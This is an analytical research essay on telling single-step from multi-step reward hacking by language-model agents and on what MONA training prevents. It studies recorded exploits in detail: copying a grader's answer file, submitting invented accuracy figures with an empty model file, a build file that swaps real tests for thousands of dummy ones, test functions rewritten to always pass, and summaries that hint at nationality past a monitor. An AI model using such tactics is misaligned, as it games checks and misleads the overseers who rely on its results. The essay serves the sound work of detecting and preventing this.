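A tester can't tell from the four returns whether a backup did anything. The check may stop as soon as it finds the setting disabled and never look for the file. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls this pattern preemption, where two routes could each have produced the outcome but only one operated. In Halpern's example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise. To show that Suzy's throw was the cause, Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. A tester could similarly hold fixed that the missing file never stopped the check, but would need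 a record of how the check ran.

Testing groups of steps soon takes a lot of computation. An episode with 64 turns contains 2,016 pairs, 41,664 sets of three and more than 10¹⁹ sets in all. In another of Halpern's examples, a candidate wins a vote by 17 to 2, so no single vote makes the difference. Similarly, if an agent faked 17 of 19 readings, each in its own turn, and a majority decided the result, no single faked reading would make the difference. The tester would have to correct eight of the faked readings at once to change the outcome, and there are 24,310 ways to choose them.

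### Three repairs and their costs

The definition could count only undesired steps. Opening and submitting would then not count, even if the tester's baseline is doing nothing. But someone has to decide which steps are undesired, and Heath describes multi-step strategies as "individually innocuous" but harmful in combination. Each of the ten trivial tests, for example, is valid and correct. An overseer who judges the steps separately might find nothing wrong with any of them and conclude that there is no multi-step hack. Judging them as parts of the whole plan avoids this mistake, but the overseer then has to understand the plan, and MONA is meant for plans that nobody understands.

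Requiring a positive interaction gives the right answer for unrelated cheats but excludes redundant setups, whose interaction is −1. It also makes the answer depend on how reward is assigned. Suppose a designer replaces the two rewards of 0.5 in case 4 with a single reward of 1 given only for full marks. The four returns become 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the interaction rises from 0 to 1, although the cheats are as unrelated as before. Adding a constant to every return, or multiplying every return by a positive number, can't change the interaction's sign.

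The interaction can be positive even when the agent gains nothing over honest work. Suppose an agent writes its notes in a private code and decodes them in the next turn, when plain notes would have worked equally well. The return is 1 if the agent both encodes and decodes or does neither, and 0 if it does only one. The interaction is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, while the gain is zero. To exclude such cases, the definition must also require a minimum gain, which again raises the question of whether 0.016 is enough.

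With three cheats, the sign is no longer reliable. The three-way term adds the return from all three cheats to the returns from each one alone, then subtracts the returns from each pair and from honest work. If all three cheats are needed for a return of 1, the result is 1. If any two are enough, it is 1 − 3 = −2. If any one is enough, it is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, the same as when all three are needed. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) points out this change of sign. Testing two cheats at a time while keeping the third in place avoids the problem, because each pair's interaction is then 1 when all three are needed and 0 when any one is enough.

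The third fix is to state the baseline: which honest actions the tester used for comparison, whether the later steps could change, and how large a loss counted. This takes little effort, but it makes the category relative to the baseline, so two researchers could count different numbers of multi-step hacks in the same log and both be right.

### The four cases

The table below compares the literal wording with a repaired version that counts only undesired steps and requires a positive interaction. The baseline is competent honest work on the task, and any loss counts.

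| Case | Literal wording | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial tests, then trivial code, in two turns | Multi-step | Multi-step |
| 2. The same text in one response | Single-step | Single-step |
| 3. A changed setting, then nine honest turns | Depends on whether ordinary steps count | Single-step |
| 4. Two unrelated cheats, each with its own reward | Multi-step | Two single-step hacks |

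Case 2 is single-step only because the footnote's rule treats the response as one step. A tester could replace the tests in the first half of the response, keep the code in the second half, and find the same interaction of 0.9 as in case 1. The step boundary doesn't affect the dependence between the two parts.

In case 4, the repaired version still classifies the cheats as single-step if the agent receives the full 1.0 at the end of the episode, whereas the credit criterion would then classify them as multi-step. The repaired version also classifies the invented figure from turn 3 as single-step, because the agent cheated only once.

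This criterion differs most from the credit and delay criteria in case 3, which both of those classify as multi-step if each response ends a step. The difference affects what to expect of MONA. If each response ends a step and the overseer sees no reason to change the setting, MONA removes the incentive for the hack in case 3, which needs only one cheat, but leaves the incentive in case 2, where one cheat sets up the other.

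## Whether the later step must have learned to cooperate

Farquhar and colleagues tried a fourth criterion to check whether one of their own hacks, from Loan Application, was really multi-step. They asked whether the agent's later step had learned to work with the earlier one, or whether an untrained model would have completed the hack just as well. In Loan Application, the second step sees only what the first step wrote.

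### Nationality in the tone of a summary

The loan applications are synthetic. The team drew each applicant's age, income, gender, education and occupation at random, and set expenses close to income. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels. They then made every "accept" applicant Welsh and every "reject" applicant English. Cash flow therefore agrees with the label in 70% of cases, and nationality agrees with it in all of them. With rewards of 1 and −1, the limit for an agent that ignores nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

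In the first turn, the agent (Gemini 1.5 Flash again) lists the factors that matter for the decision. A frozen Flash model acts as the monitor and rates how strongly the list reveals nationality, from 0 to 10. Each point lowers the agent's reward by 0.1.

To find out why ordinary-RL agents exceeded the 0.4 limit and MONA agents did not, the team trained agents with five random seeds, then changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the label the same. The ordinary-RL agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' reward barely changed.

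The ordinary-RL agents hinted at nationality through the tone of their summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary praised her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the team changed her nationality to English, the summary warned that her margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. Other summaries made a reasonable application look weak by dwelling on missing information, such as a credit history.

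A hint in the summary is useless unless the decision responds to it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls these two parts positive signaling, where a message depends on what the sender observes or does, and positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does. In simple games, the paper found agents whose messages predicted their own next actions but had no effect on their partners.

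The changed-nationality test establishes both parts, because the decision can't change unless the summary carries information about nationality and the decision step reacts to it. But the test doesn't show that the agent had to learn this reaction, since most readers would be more inclined to reject an applicant after a gloomy summary.

### The learned decision advantage

To separate the two possibilities, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and let it make the decisions. They then calculated:

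learned decision advantage = (agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward

A low value means an untrained reader does almost as well with the summaries as the agent does. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern of the results.

| | Agent's reward | Frozen model's reward | Difference | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, early | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Ordinary RL, late | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
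| MONA | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |

In the experiment, the advantage was about 50% for MONA, while for ordinary RL it started low and rose gradually to a similar level by the end of training. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent first learned a strategy they call "single-step", which needed little coordination because its summaries exploited the way the base model already reacted to tone. They conclude that it later found a better strategy, which they call "multi-step", in which its own decision step became good at decoding nationality while the frozen model did worse.

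The low starting value is weaker evidence than it looks. Before training, the agent and the frozen model are essentially the same model, so the advantage must be close to zero whatever the agent later learns. If the frozen model earned more than 0.4 from the agent's summaries, that would be stronger evidence, because no reader can do that without information about nationality. In the invented figures, the frozen model does so both early and late.

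### A high score without a hack

MONA's 50% is a bigger problem for the measure, because the MONA agents weren't hacking. Their reward was close to 0.4, so an advantage of 50% means the frozen model earned about 0.2 from the same summaries. The agent was right about 70% of the time and the frozen model about 60%. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the MONA agent learned to write neutral summaries and then make the correct decision from them. The frozen model may have given weight to a doctorate or a steady job, neither of which predicts the label in this dataset. The measure therefore shows how much the reward depends on a trained second step, whether that step learned to cheat or to decide correctly.

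Dividing by the agent's reward adds to the confusion. In the table, late ordinary RL and MONA have the same advantage, although the trained decision step is worth 0.45 in one and 0.20 in the other. The ratio also becomes unstable when the agent's reward is near zero, which can easily happen in a task where the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one.

The result also depends on the frozen model. Suppose the tester replaced Flash with a short program that accepts an applicant whenever income exceeds expenses. The program would earn 0.4 from any summary that states both figures. With the agents' rewards from the table, the advantage would be 0% for MONA, 33% for early ordinary RL and 56% for late ordinary RL. The early hack would now appear to involve coordination, because the program ignores tone. If the tester used a frozen copy of the agent, every advantage would be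 0%.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) describes a similar dependence in training for reasoning. Its method rewards each step of a model's reasoning according to how much the step helps a separate model, called the prover, to succeed. Different provers had very different effects on training. According to the paper, a prover should help only if it can distinguish between the steps the first model might take. A decision-maker that ignores tone would fail this condition, because it can't distinguish a hinting summary from a neutral one.

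Research on cooperation between agents offers a better comparison. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) scores agents both with the partner they trained with (self-play) and with partners from other pairs (cross-play). In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues treat a large gap between the two scores as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training. They discarded 11 of their 22 implementations because the agents played badly even with their own partners, so that incompetence wouldn't be mistaken for a failure to coordinate.

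In Loan Application, a tester could give the summaries from one ordinary-RL run to the decision step from another. Both runs would have been trained on the task, so ordinary skill would largely not account for a performance gap between original and swapped pairs. MONA agents should show almost no gap, since all of their decision steps rely on cash flow. A large gap for ordinary-RL runs would mean that each had developed its own code. If there were no gap, the result would be harder to interpret, because every run might have developed the same obvious code, in which English applicants get gloomy summaries.

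### Which step has to learn

The early strategy already involves both turns. The pressure to hint comes from the reward for the decision, so even this early strategy is multi-step under the credit criterion. MONA's results support this classification. If myopic training could have reinforced the early strategy, the MONA agents should have learned it too, but they did not.

The later change is partly in the decision step, which becomes better at reading the tone. Its own reward reinforces this improvement immediately, under MONA as well as under ordinary RL. If a MONA agent's summaries happened to hint at nationality, training would still reward the decision step for using the hint, because MONA removes only the incentive to put the hint there. The learned decision advantage thus depends heavily on learning that MONA doesn't affect, so it is a poor guide to which hacks MONA will prevent.

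The measure is more useful for monitoring. An overseer can at least notice that a summary is gloomy and ask whether the figures justify it. If the agent's summaries become more informative to its own decision step and less informative to other readers, they are turning into a private code, which is much harder to check.

### When the decision-maker cannot learn

A companion experiment shows that a hack can span two steps even if the model taking the second step never learns. Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with MONA but changed how they calculated approval for the summary. They gave the summary to a frozen model, which decided on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as approval, instead of asking a language model to rate the summary. The agents quickly learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the frozen model's decisions followed. The reward once again changed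 with the applicant's nationality.

The gradient comparison explains why. Approval from a frozen model μ largely restores the term that MONA removes. On average, the restored term equals:

E_μ[r₂ | a₁] · ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁)

Here E_μ[r₂ | a₁] is the expected reward when μ decides from the summary a₁. In ordinary RL, the agent's own policy π makes the decision instead. If μ is a copy of the agent from before training, the two terms are equal on average at the first update, so this form of approval initially restores exactly the pressure that MONA removed. The terms diverge later because an ordinary-RL agent can develop a code that only it can interpret, whereas approval based on the frozen μ rewards only hints that μ already responds to.

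Developers have reason to use rewards like this because they can help a model learn when final rewards are rare. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a method that scores each reasoning step by how much it changes another policy's expected success. That policy takes the best of four attempts by a reference model. The method estimates these scores by running attempts onward from each step, much as the approval experiment did. However, using such scores as approval in MONA would make multi-step hacks possible again.

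A person could take the frozen model's place. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who finishes the task in a simulator and uses the resulting reward as approval. The agent would then have an incentive to nudge the overseer into unknowingly completing a hack.

The criteria disagree about these three versions of the hack:

| Criterion | Ordinary RL, early | Ordinary RL, late | Approval from a frozen model |
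|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Multi-step | Multi-step | Single-step |
| Smallest horizon | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dependence, with a cash-flow decision as the honest baseline | Multi-step | Multi-step | Multi-step |
| Learned cooperation | Single-step | Multi-step | Single-step |

In the last column, the credit criterion gives "single-step" because the summary is now rewarded in its own turn. If rewards computed from later outcomes count as credit that has already crossed a boundary, the answer becomes "multi-step". This experiment is the best argument for that change to the criterion, since the agent learned the same behaviour as before and only how reward was assigned had changed. However, the evidence comes from one environment, Camera Dropbox, and Heath left approval based on roll-outs to future work.

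The dependence criterion is the only one that gives the same answer throughout, but that is because of its baseline. The learned decision advantage is itself a replacement test on the second step, except that it substitutes a frozen model's decision instead of an honest one. Against that baseline, reacting to a gloomy summary counts as ordinary behaviour, so only the summary counts as a cheat.

### Cooperation inside one response

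The same cooperation can develop when the reasoning and the recommendation are not separate steps. *Do models say what they learn?* reports on a similar loan task in which a small chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote both in a single response. Training rewarded the format and the final answer but not the content of the reasoning. The correct answer was always to approve Canadians and reject Americans.

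After training, the model's recommendations matched this rule about 99.5% of the time, but the model never gave nationality as a reason. In its reasoning, it treated a shortfall of $1,090 as a minor concern for a Canadian applicant and as a sign of financial strain for an otherwise identical American.

The researchers then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the application, kept the original reasoning and had the model produce a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed its earlier reasoning even when the application in front of it pointed the other way. (This doesn't prove that it needed the reasoning, as it might also have learned to decide straight from the application.)

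This is a trained counterpart of case 2. An early passage contains the hint and a later passage acts on it, but the footnote's rule counts both as one step, and MONA would leave the incentive in place. A tester could still give the reasoning to an untrained copy of the model and calculate a learned decision advantage.

### The four cases

To apply the measure to the four cases, suppose that a frozen model takes over after the first turn and works honestly. In the sorting version of case 1, it would receive ten trivial tests and write `return sorted(A)`, which scores 0.984, compared with the agent's 1. In case 3, it would be as certain as the agent to pass the final check. In case 4, it would keep the 0.5 from the first cheat but miss the 0.5 from the second.

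| Case | Learned decision advantage | If a high value means multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial tests, then trivial code, in two turns | 1.6% | Single-step |
| 2. The same text in one response | None, as there is no later step | Single-step |
| 3. A changed setting, then nine honest turns | 0% | Single-step |
| 4. Two unrelated cheats, each with its own reward | 50% | Multi-step |

Case 1 would score higher on a problem that the frozen model couldn't solve even against easy tests. As it stands, the measure classifies the clearest multi-step hack as single-step and two unrelated cheats as multi-step.

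The tester can avoid both errors by also measuring what the trained second step is worth after an honest first turn, and subtracting that. The result is zero in case 4 and 0.9 in case 1. These are the interaction terms from the dependence criterion. The test for learned cooperation, once corrected for ordinary skill, is therefore a test for dependence with a frozen model as the baseline.

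## How the criteria sort exploits recorded in recent agents

The four test cases are invented. Farquhar and colleagues also built small environments, because multi-step hacking in realistic ones takes complex forms that are hard to predict. Since 2025, researchers have recorded hundreds of exploits by language-model agents that write code, run commands and work for hours. Most of these researchers were not trying to distinguish single-step from multi-step hacks, so anyone applying the criteria has to work out from each record when the agent was rewarded, which actions were undesired and whether any of them depended on another.

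### More exploits in longer chains

The Reward Hacking Benchmark, which Thaman published in May 2026, is designed to vary the length of the work. Agents use a command line and a Python interpreter for jobs such as cleaning data, tracing faults in logs and speeding up programs. In the independent setting, each task stands alone. In the chained setting, an agent works through two to seven tasks in order and needs the results of earlier tasks for later ones. For example, it first finds the period when a fault occurred, then extracts the identifiers of the affected requests, then matches them to stored records.

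The 13 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, used exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, somewhat more common at three and four, and much more common at five, then levelled off at six and seven.

A chain counts as exploited if the agent cheats anywhere in it, so longer chains have more chances to qualify, and this pattern doesn't show that agents spread their exploits over more steps. An agent that cheated independently in 2% of tasks would cheat at least once in 9.6% of five-task chains. That effect would grow gradually with chain length, however, and Thaman attributes the jump to a change in how tasks are graded. In all four families of tasks, the fifth task is the first that the grader checks against data or criteria the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer verify its own honest work. The jump also rests on few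 observations. Thaman ran 65 chains of each length, five per model, so the average rate of 8.1% at five tasks amounts to about five exploited chains.

The types of exploit are more informative than the chain lengths. Thaman distinguishes six, and two of them usually involve preparation. In sequence manipulation, the most common type at 31% of exploits, an agent skips or forges required earlier work to get to the later work. In tampering, it changes the evaluation code or its settings before the evaluation runs, much as in case 3. In leakage, an agent takes answers from files outside the intended task, so it has to find something but not change anything. In two other types, an agent writes a minimal output to satisfy a weak format check or hard-codes the visible test cases. In either case, it may read the checker first and then act once. In the last type, an agent tries to crash or stall the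 grader, which earned no credit in the benchmark.

The labels still don't show which hacks are multi-step. "Sequence manipulation" can cover both a forged file that three later tasks rely on and one false figure in a final report. When a run contains several types, Thaman records all of them but names one as primary, using a fixed order that puts tampering first. If an agent disables a check and then submits forged work, any total by primary type counts the run only as tampering and omits the combination, which is the information needed to apply the dependence criterion.

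Thaman describes two runs in more detail. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to find matching identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. It listed the contents of the task folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them, using two tool calls in total. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the submission checker's code, worked out that the checker would never open the model file, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file in place of the model.

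### One decisive act in a long run

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 software projects that they estimate would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on every project, for a total of 1,300 runs. A language-model judge then read each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

The paper separates attempts from exploits by this score. A run that scores at least 0.3 contains an attempt, which may be only probing the checker or reading a solution file. A run that scores at least 0.85 contains an exploit, meaning that a deliberate bypass was still present in the work the agent submitted. An exploit counts as successful only if it also earned the reward. Of all runs, 179 (13.8%) contained an attempt. In 132 of these (10.2% of all runs), the agent submitted an exploit, but none succeeded. In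 the other 47, the agent probed or drafted something but did not submit a clear bypass.

The count of zero accepted exploits covers only those the audit found. An exploit that left no trace and passed would look like honest success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The written definitions require a high reward or a high return, so strictly speaking, none of the 132 exploits is a reward hack of either kind. They can be classified only by which kind each would have been if the checker had accepted it.

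Several attempts took 30 to 40 or more trajectory steps, which are numbered entries in the log of a run. That is long compared with the two calls o3 needed, but short for this benchmark, where the paper gives a median of 2,347 steps. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. A trajectory step can be cheating, honest work, planning or looking around, so the count doesn't measure how many steps an exploit needed.

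One of the two runs that Desai and colleagues describe at length shows how much can fit into a single action. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rewrite a very large system in another programming language. After about 25 trajectory steps, it concluded that completing the task honestly was infeasible and began to plan a bypass. The grader required at least 3,000 passing tests and no failures, and restored the original tests before compiling the project. The agent therefore planted code in a build file that would run during compilation, empty the real tests and add 3,005 dummy ones.

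Both halves were necessary, because too few tests would have passed without the dummy tests, and the real tests would have failed without the emptying. If a pass counts as 1 and we ignore the grader's other defences, the interaction term is 1, as it is for the false record that an agent plants and later cites. But an agent can write the whole file in one tool call, and the footnote's rule would then treat the complete scheme as one step.

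In the second run, by contrast, the exploit is a single change. Gemini 3.5 Flash did substantial honest work on an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. At trajectory step 1,505, it planned to replace an unfinished validation function with one that would recognise the invalid examples in the test suite and reject exactly those. The earlier work was also necessary to pass, because the grader required all 31,767 test cases to succeed, but an honest agent would have done that work too.

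An undesired sequence can consist mostly of searching. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks in an environment with no network access and no trace of the solution. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The searches typically began after an honest attempt stalled, then moved from the project's version history to its hidden storage and finally to the rest of the machine. Because there was nothing to find, these runs contain many undesired steps that gained the models nothing.

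If the answer had been there, finding it and copying it would have been two dependent steps, because the agent can't copy what it hasn't found. They would form a multi-step hack only if the search itself was undesired. Gui counts deliberately searching for the solution as cheating but allows routine commands that happen to reveal it. Thaman likewise treats listing a folder as harmless. By that standard, o3 took one undesired step after an ordinary one.

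Some agents don't need to search for an exploit. The evaluation organisation METR found that o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass, though the second set may also have been harder and used different agent software. Showing an agent the scoring function can considerably shorten its run without changing the exploit.

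Long runs can also contain several unrelated exploits. For *BenchShield* (2026), annotators examined 456 runs and found reward hacking in 314, of which 80 contained more than one independent exploit. These 80 are real counterparts of case 4. The annotators also traced the causal chain of each exploit, and the first link was almost never an attack on the reward itself. Agents usually did legitimate work before they began to cheat.

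### A test function rewritten in the same response

The training experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) is close to case 2. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. In a single response of at most 2,048 tokens, a model wrote its program and could also replace the function that tested it. The reward was 0.5 if the code compiled, plus another 3 if it passed the tests.

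Both models went through the same three phases with every random seed. For about ten training updates they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests contained examples that their own programs failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 updates they went back to rewriting the tests, now using a test function that reported success without checking anything. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9%. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to the hack.

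In the first phase, the program had to pass the invented tests, so the exploit needed the two passages to fit together. The later version works with any program that compiles. Training therefore removed the need for the passages to fit together instead of making them fit better, and the hack would still earn reward if an untrained model wrote the program.

The dependence criterion gives a similar answer. After learning to hack, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of problems when it couldn't alter the tests, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without access to the tests. If all programs compile, the expected rewards are roughly as follows.

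| Tests | Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | From the hacking model | 3.5 |
| Fake | From the honestly trained model | 3.5 |
| Real | From the hacking model | 0.54 |
| Real | From the honestly trained model | 0.96 |

The interaction is 3.5 − 3.5 − 0.54 + 0.96 = 0.42, while the hack gains 2.54 over honest work. Restoring an honest program but keeping the fake tests would not lower the reward, so the fake test function is the only necessary cheat. It merely allows the bad program to pass. In the sorting example from Test-driven Development, by contrast, the agent adapted its program to the tests to save a few characters.

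Other training studies also concentrate on short exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* trained Qwen3-4B in two environments, one where it could overwrite the tests and one that partly rewarded sycophancy, a single-step hack. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* limited responses to 512 tokens and did not study exploits that build up over several turns, which it left to future work. Among these studies, the ones that observed a model learning to hack used short tasks, and the ones with long runs tested models that had already finished training.

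### Five exploits side by side

The table applies the criteria to five of these exploits as if each had earned its reward, and includes the exploit from Test-driven Development for comparison. "Steps taken" uses each source's own count. The delay is the number of turns between the last undesired action and the reward.

| Exploit | Steps taken | Undesired steps | Reward boundaries crossed | Delay in turns | Setup action needed |
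|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied answer file | 2 tool calls | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Invented figures and empty model file | Not stated | 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 or more | Depends on the baseline |
| Planted build file | More than 25 | 1 or more | 0 | 1 or more | Yes, within one file |
| Validator that recognises the tests | More than 1,500 | 1 | 0 | 1 or more | No |
| Replaced test function | 1 response | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
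| Trivial tests, then trivial code | 2 turns | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Only the last row has a reward between the undesired actions. The other five exploits were each scored once, at the end. If only rewards end a step, all five are single-step, including the one that came after 1,500 trajectory steps. The trivial tests set up a payoff that comes one turn later, while the trivial code earns its reward in the turn it is written.

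Counting each response as a separate step changes how the first four exploits are classified, but this can be misleading. In Thaman's setup, an agent either calls a tool or signals that it has finished, so an agent that copies the answer file must read the tool's reply and take one more turn before it can receive any reward. Every exploit carried out through a tool call is therefore delayed by at least one turn and counts as multi-step under the credit criterion, however simple it is. A developer could avoid this by treating the final signal as part of the preceding step.

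Whether the invented figures and the empty model file were necessary depends on the baseline. The checker required both a report and a model file, so an agent that supplied only one would have failed. If the alternative to each forgery is doing nothing, both were necessary and the pair is a multi-step hack, provided the agent made them in separate steps. Compared with competent honest work, however, neither was necessary, because the checker would also have accepted an honestly trained model and honest figures.

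The copied answers raise the same difficulty. When Thaman removed the grader's file from the environment, the same agent solved the task honestly. Honest work would have earned the same reward, so copying only saved the agent about six tool calls. The written definition of single-step hacking covers this case because it requires only an undesired action and a high reward. A test based on lost reward doesn't detect the copying, because the return doesn't include effort.

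The planted build file and the validator may each be a single edit, but they differ in the last column because the build file has two parts that each fail without the other, while the validator has only one part. An overseer reading the build file could see how its parts interact, but would have to know that the grader restores the tests before compiling. With the validator, the overseer would instead have to notice that the code recognises particular tests.

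### What a verdict would need

Most of these records come from evaluations of finished models, in which "reward" means the checker's score. No training update followed, so no credit crossed any boundary. *SWE-Marathon*, the Reward Hacking Benchmark and *BAITBENCH* (2026) all work this way. *BAITBENCH* planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven agents to be reward hacking. The table can therefore show how training would treat an exploit under an assumed reward scheme, but not how the agent acquired the habit.

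Gui argues that models learned to search for answers in earlier training environments that accidentally contained them. If so, the boundaries that matter are the ones in those environments, which none of these reports describes. Thaman's comparison of two related models fits this view. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RL from the same base model. But their later training also differed in other ways, and we can't tell from the comparison whether the habit was first rewarded within one step or across several.

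Even the score can be ambiguous. The invented figures passed every check the agent could read but failed when the grader recomputed them on hidden data, so whether the exploit succeeded depends on which test counts. *BenchShield* reports that a run's ordinary records almost never establish a link between an exploit attempt and the reward. Without that link, one can't tell which of several cheats produced the score, or whether any did.

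The largest gap concerns dependence, because none of the exploit reports above applies the replacement test to the runs it describes, although tools for doing so exist. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state before a chosen action, substitutes another action and lets the agent continue. It also replays the original action as a control, because an agent may behave differently the second time even after the same action. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses a similar comparison to assign credit in training. When an agent's edit at turn 12 led to a pass and a sampled alternative led to a failure, the edit received a credit of 1, which is 1 for the pass minus 0 for the failure.

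*TrajEvolve* (2026) comes closest to what the dependence criterion requires. It removes one step at a time from a successful run, replays the rest and lists the later steps that no longer work. In a household task where the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table, removing the visit to the countertop made it impossible to take, clean or place the knife. Four other actions were redundant. The same procedure could separate search steps from setup steps in a recorded exploit, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that earlier replay studies did not report how faithfully their replays reproduced the original runs.

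*TrajEvolve* applies this test only to runs that succeeded, because removing a step from a failed run can't show that success depended on it. All 132 exploits submitted in *SWE-Marathon* failed, so a tester would have to switch off the defence that caught each one and confirm that the exploit then earned the reward before removing any steps.

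## Whether dependence on the chosen step size makes the distinction arbitrary

Anyone who classifies a recorded exploit must first decide what counts as a step, and that choice can change the result. Fifty commands count as fifty steps if an agent sends them one at a time, but as one step if it sends them in a single script. A critic might conclude that "multi-step" only describes how the actions are counted. The critic could mean that the line is relative, vague or indeterminate, and only indeterminacy would defeat the distinction entirely.

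### Relative, vague or indeterminate

A distinction is relative if how it applies depends on something one has to specify first. Suppose a firm sends an invoice in January and receives the money in March. The two events fall in different accounting periods if the firm closes its books monthly, and in the same period if it closes them quarterly. Accounting periods are still meaningful, because any two auditors who know the length of the period will agree on whether the events fall in the same one.

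Under the credit criterion, the line between single-step and multi-step hacks is relative in the same way. Once a developer has fixed the step boundaries and the rewards, the criterion classifies each hack in only one way.

The choice of step size also affects the classification less than one might expect. A ten-turn task has nine places where a boundary could fall, so a developer can group its turns into steps in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The hack in case 3 is single-step in only one of these, the grouping with no boundaries. For the invented figure in turn 3, the two possible boundaries before the cheat make no difference, but any of the seven after it would make the hack multi-step.

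| Exploit | Possible groupings | Groupings that make it single-step |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: trivial tests, then trivial code | 2 | 1 |
| Case 3: a changed setting, then nine honest turns | 512 | 1 |
| An invented figure in turn 3, with one reward after turn 10 | 512 | 4 |
| Case 4, in a ten-turn task | 512 | 512 |

The counts assume that no step ends partway through a turn and that no penalty follows the cheat. If a cheat earned a reward of 1 in its own turn and a penalty of 2 in the next, merging the two turns into one step would remove the incentive to cheat.

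A distinction is vague if it has borderline cases. The written definitions are vague about how high a "high" reward has to be, which is why a difference of 0.016 caused trouble in the sorting example. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar difficulty in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a critique of the idea behind MONA. He worries about models planning something dangerous within one step, but only if the step involves "substantial" thinking. He ranks an hour with a large scratchpad and a saved copy of the internet above one pass through GPT-4, and that above one pass through GPT-2, but he can't say where on this scale he would stop worrying. Most useful categories have borderline cases. No exact height makes a person tall, for example, but someone who is two metres clearly is. Vagueness would be a serious problem only if most real exploits fell near the border.

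A distinction is indeterminate if its definition gives no answer, or two incompatible ones, even after the steps and rewards are fixed. The definition as written gives two answers for case 4, because each cheat counts as a single-step hack and the pair also counts as a multi-step one. For case 3, it gives no answer until someone decides whether ordinary turns count. These problems would defeat the distinction if no better definition were available, but they are faults in the wording, since the credit criterion gives one answer for case 4 and stating the baseline settles case 3.

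The line still depends on the chosen step size, which is harmless only if developers have a good reason to prefer one step size to another. Otherwise, a developer could treat every episode as one step and truthfully report that its agents never commit multi-step hacks.

### The largest step an overseer can evaluate

Farquhar and colleagues give reasons for choosing one step size over another. Most environments, they write, have a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one HTTP call (a single request from a program to a web server). They advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous.

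What an overseer can evaluate depends on the overseer's skill, time and tools. How much damage an agent can do in one step depends on the agent's abilities and permissions. A weak agent that can only read files might safely take hour-long steps, but an agent that can move money could cause a serious loss with one HTTP call. That call would already be too large a step, and because it can't usefully be split, the designer would have to restrict the agent's permissions instead. Farquhar and colleagues accept that for agents with strongly superhuman abilities, the limit on step size may be tight and hard to determine.

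If designers could follow this advice perfectly, their choice of step would not be arbitrary, because the line would mark the limit of what overseers can evaluate. Overseers could catch every single-step hack, and MONA would remove the incentive for multi-step hacks.

If the step size depends on how long a response overseers can reliably check, the line between single-step and multi-step reward hacking would move whenever that length changed. Suppose a developer plants cheats in some responses and requires overseers to catch at least 90% of them. The overseers catch 96% in responses of 500 tokens, 91% at 2,000 tokens and 78% at 8,000, so the developer sets the step at 2,000 tokens. The next model hides its cheats better, and overseers catch 92% at 500 tokens but only 82% at 2,000, so the developer shortens the step to 500. An exploit that takes 1,500 tokens now changes from single-step to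 multi-step, although the agent would carry it out in the same way.

Tests like this one are also a poor guide to the limit, because developers can plant only known cheats, while the main reason to use MONA is that agents may find new ones. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, since even a short build file like the one Gemini 3.1 Pro planted is hard to judge without knowing how the grader works. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, but that this can make single-step hacking more likely. An overseer who relies on such explanations may become easier to persuade but no more accurate.

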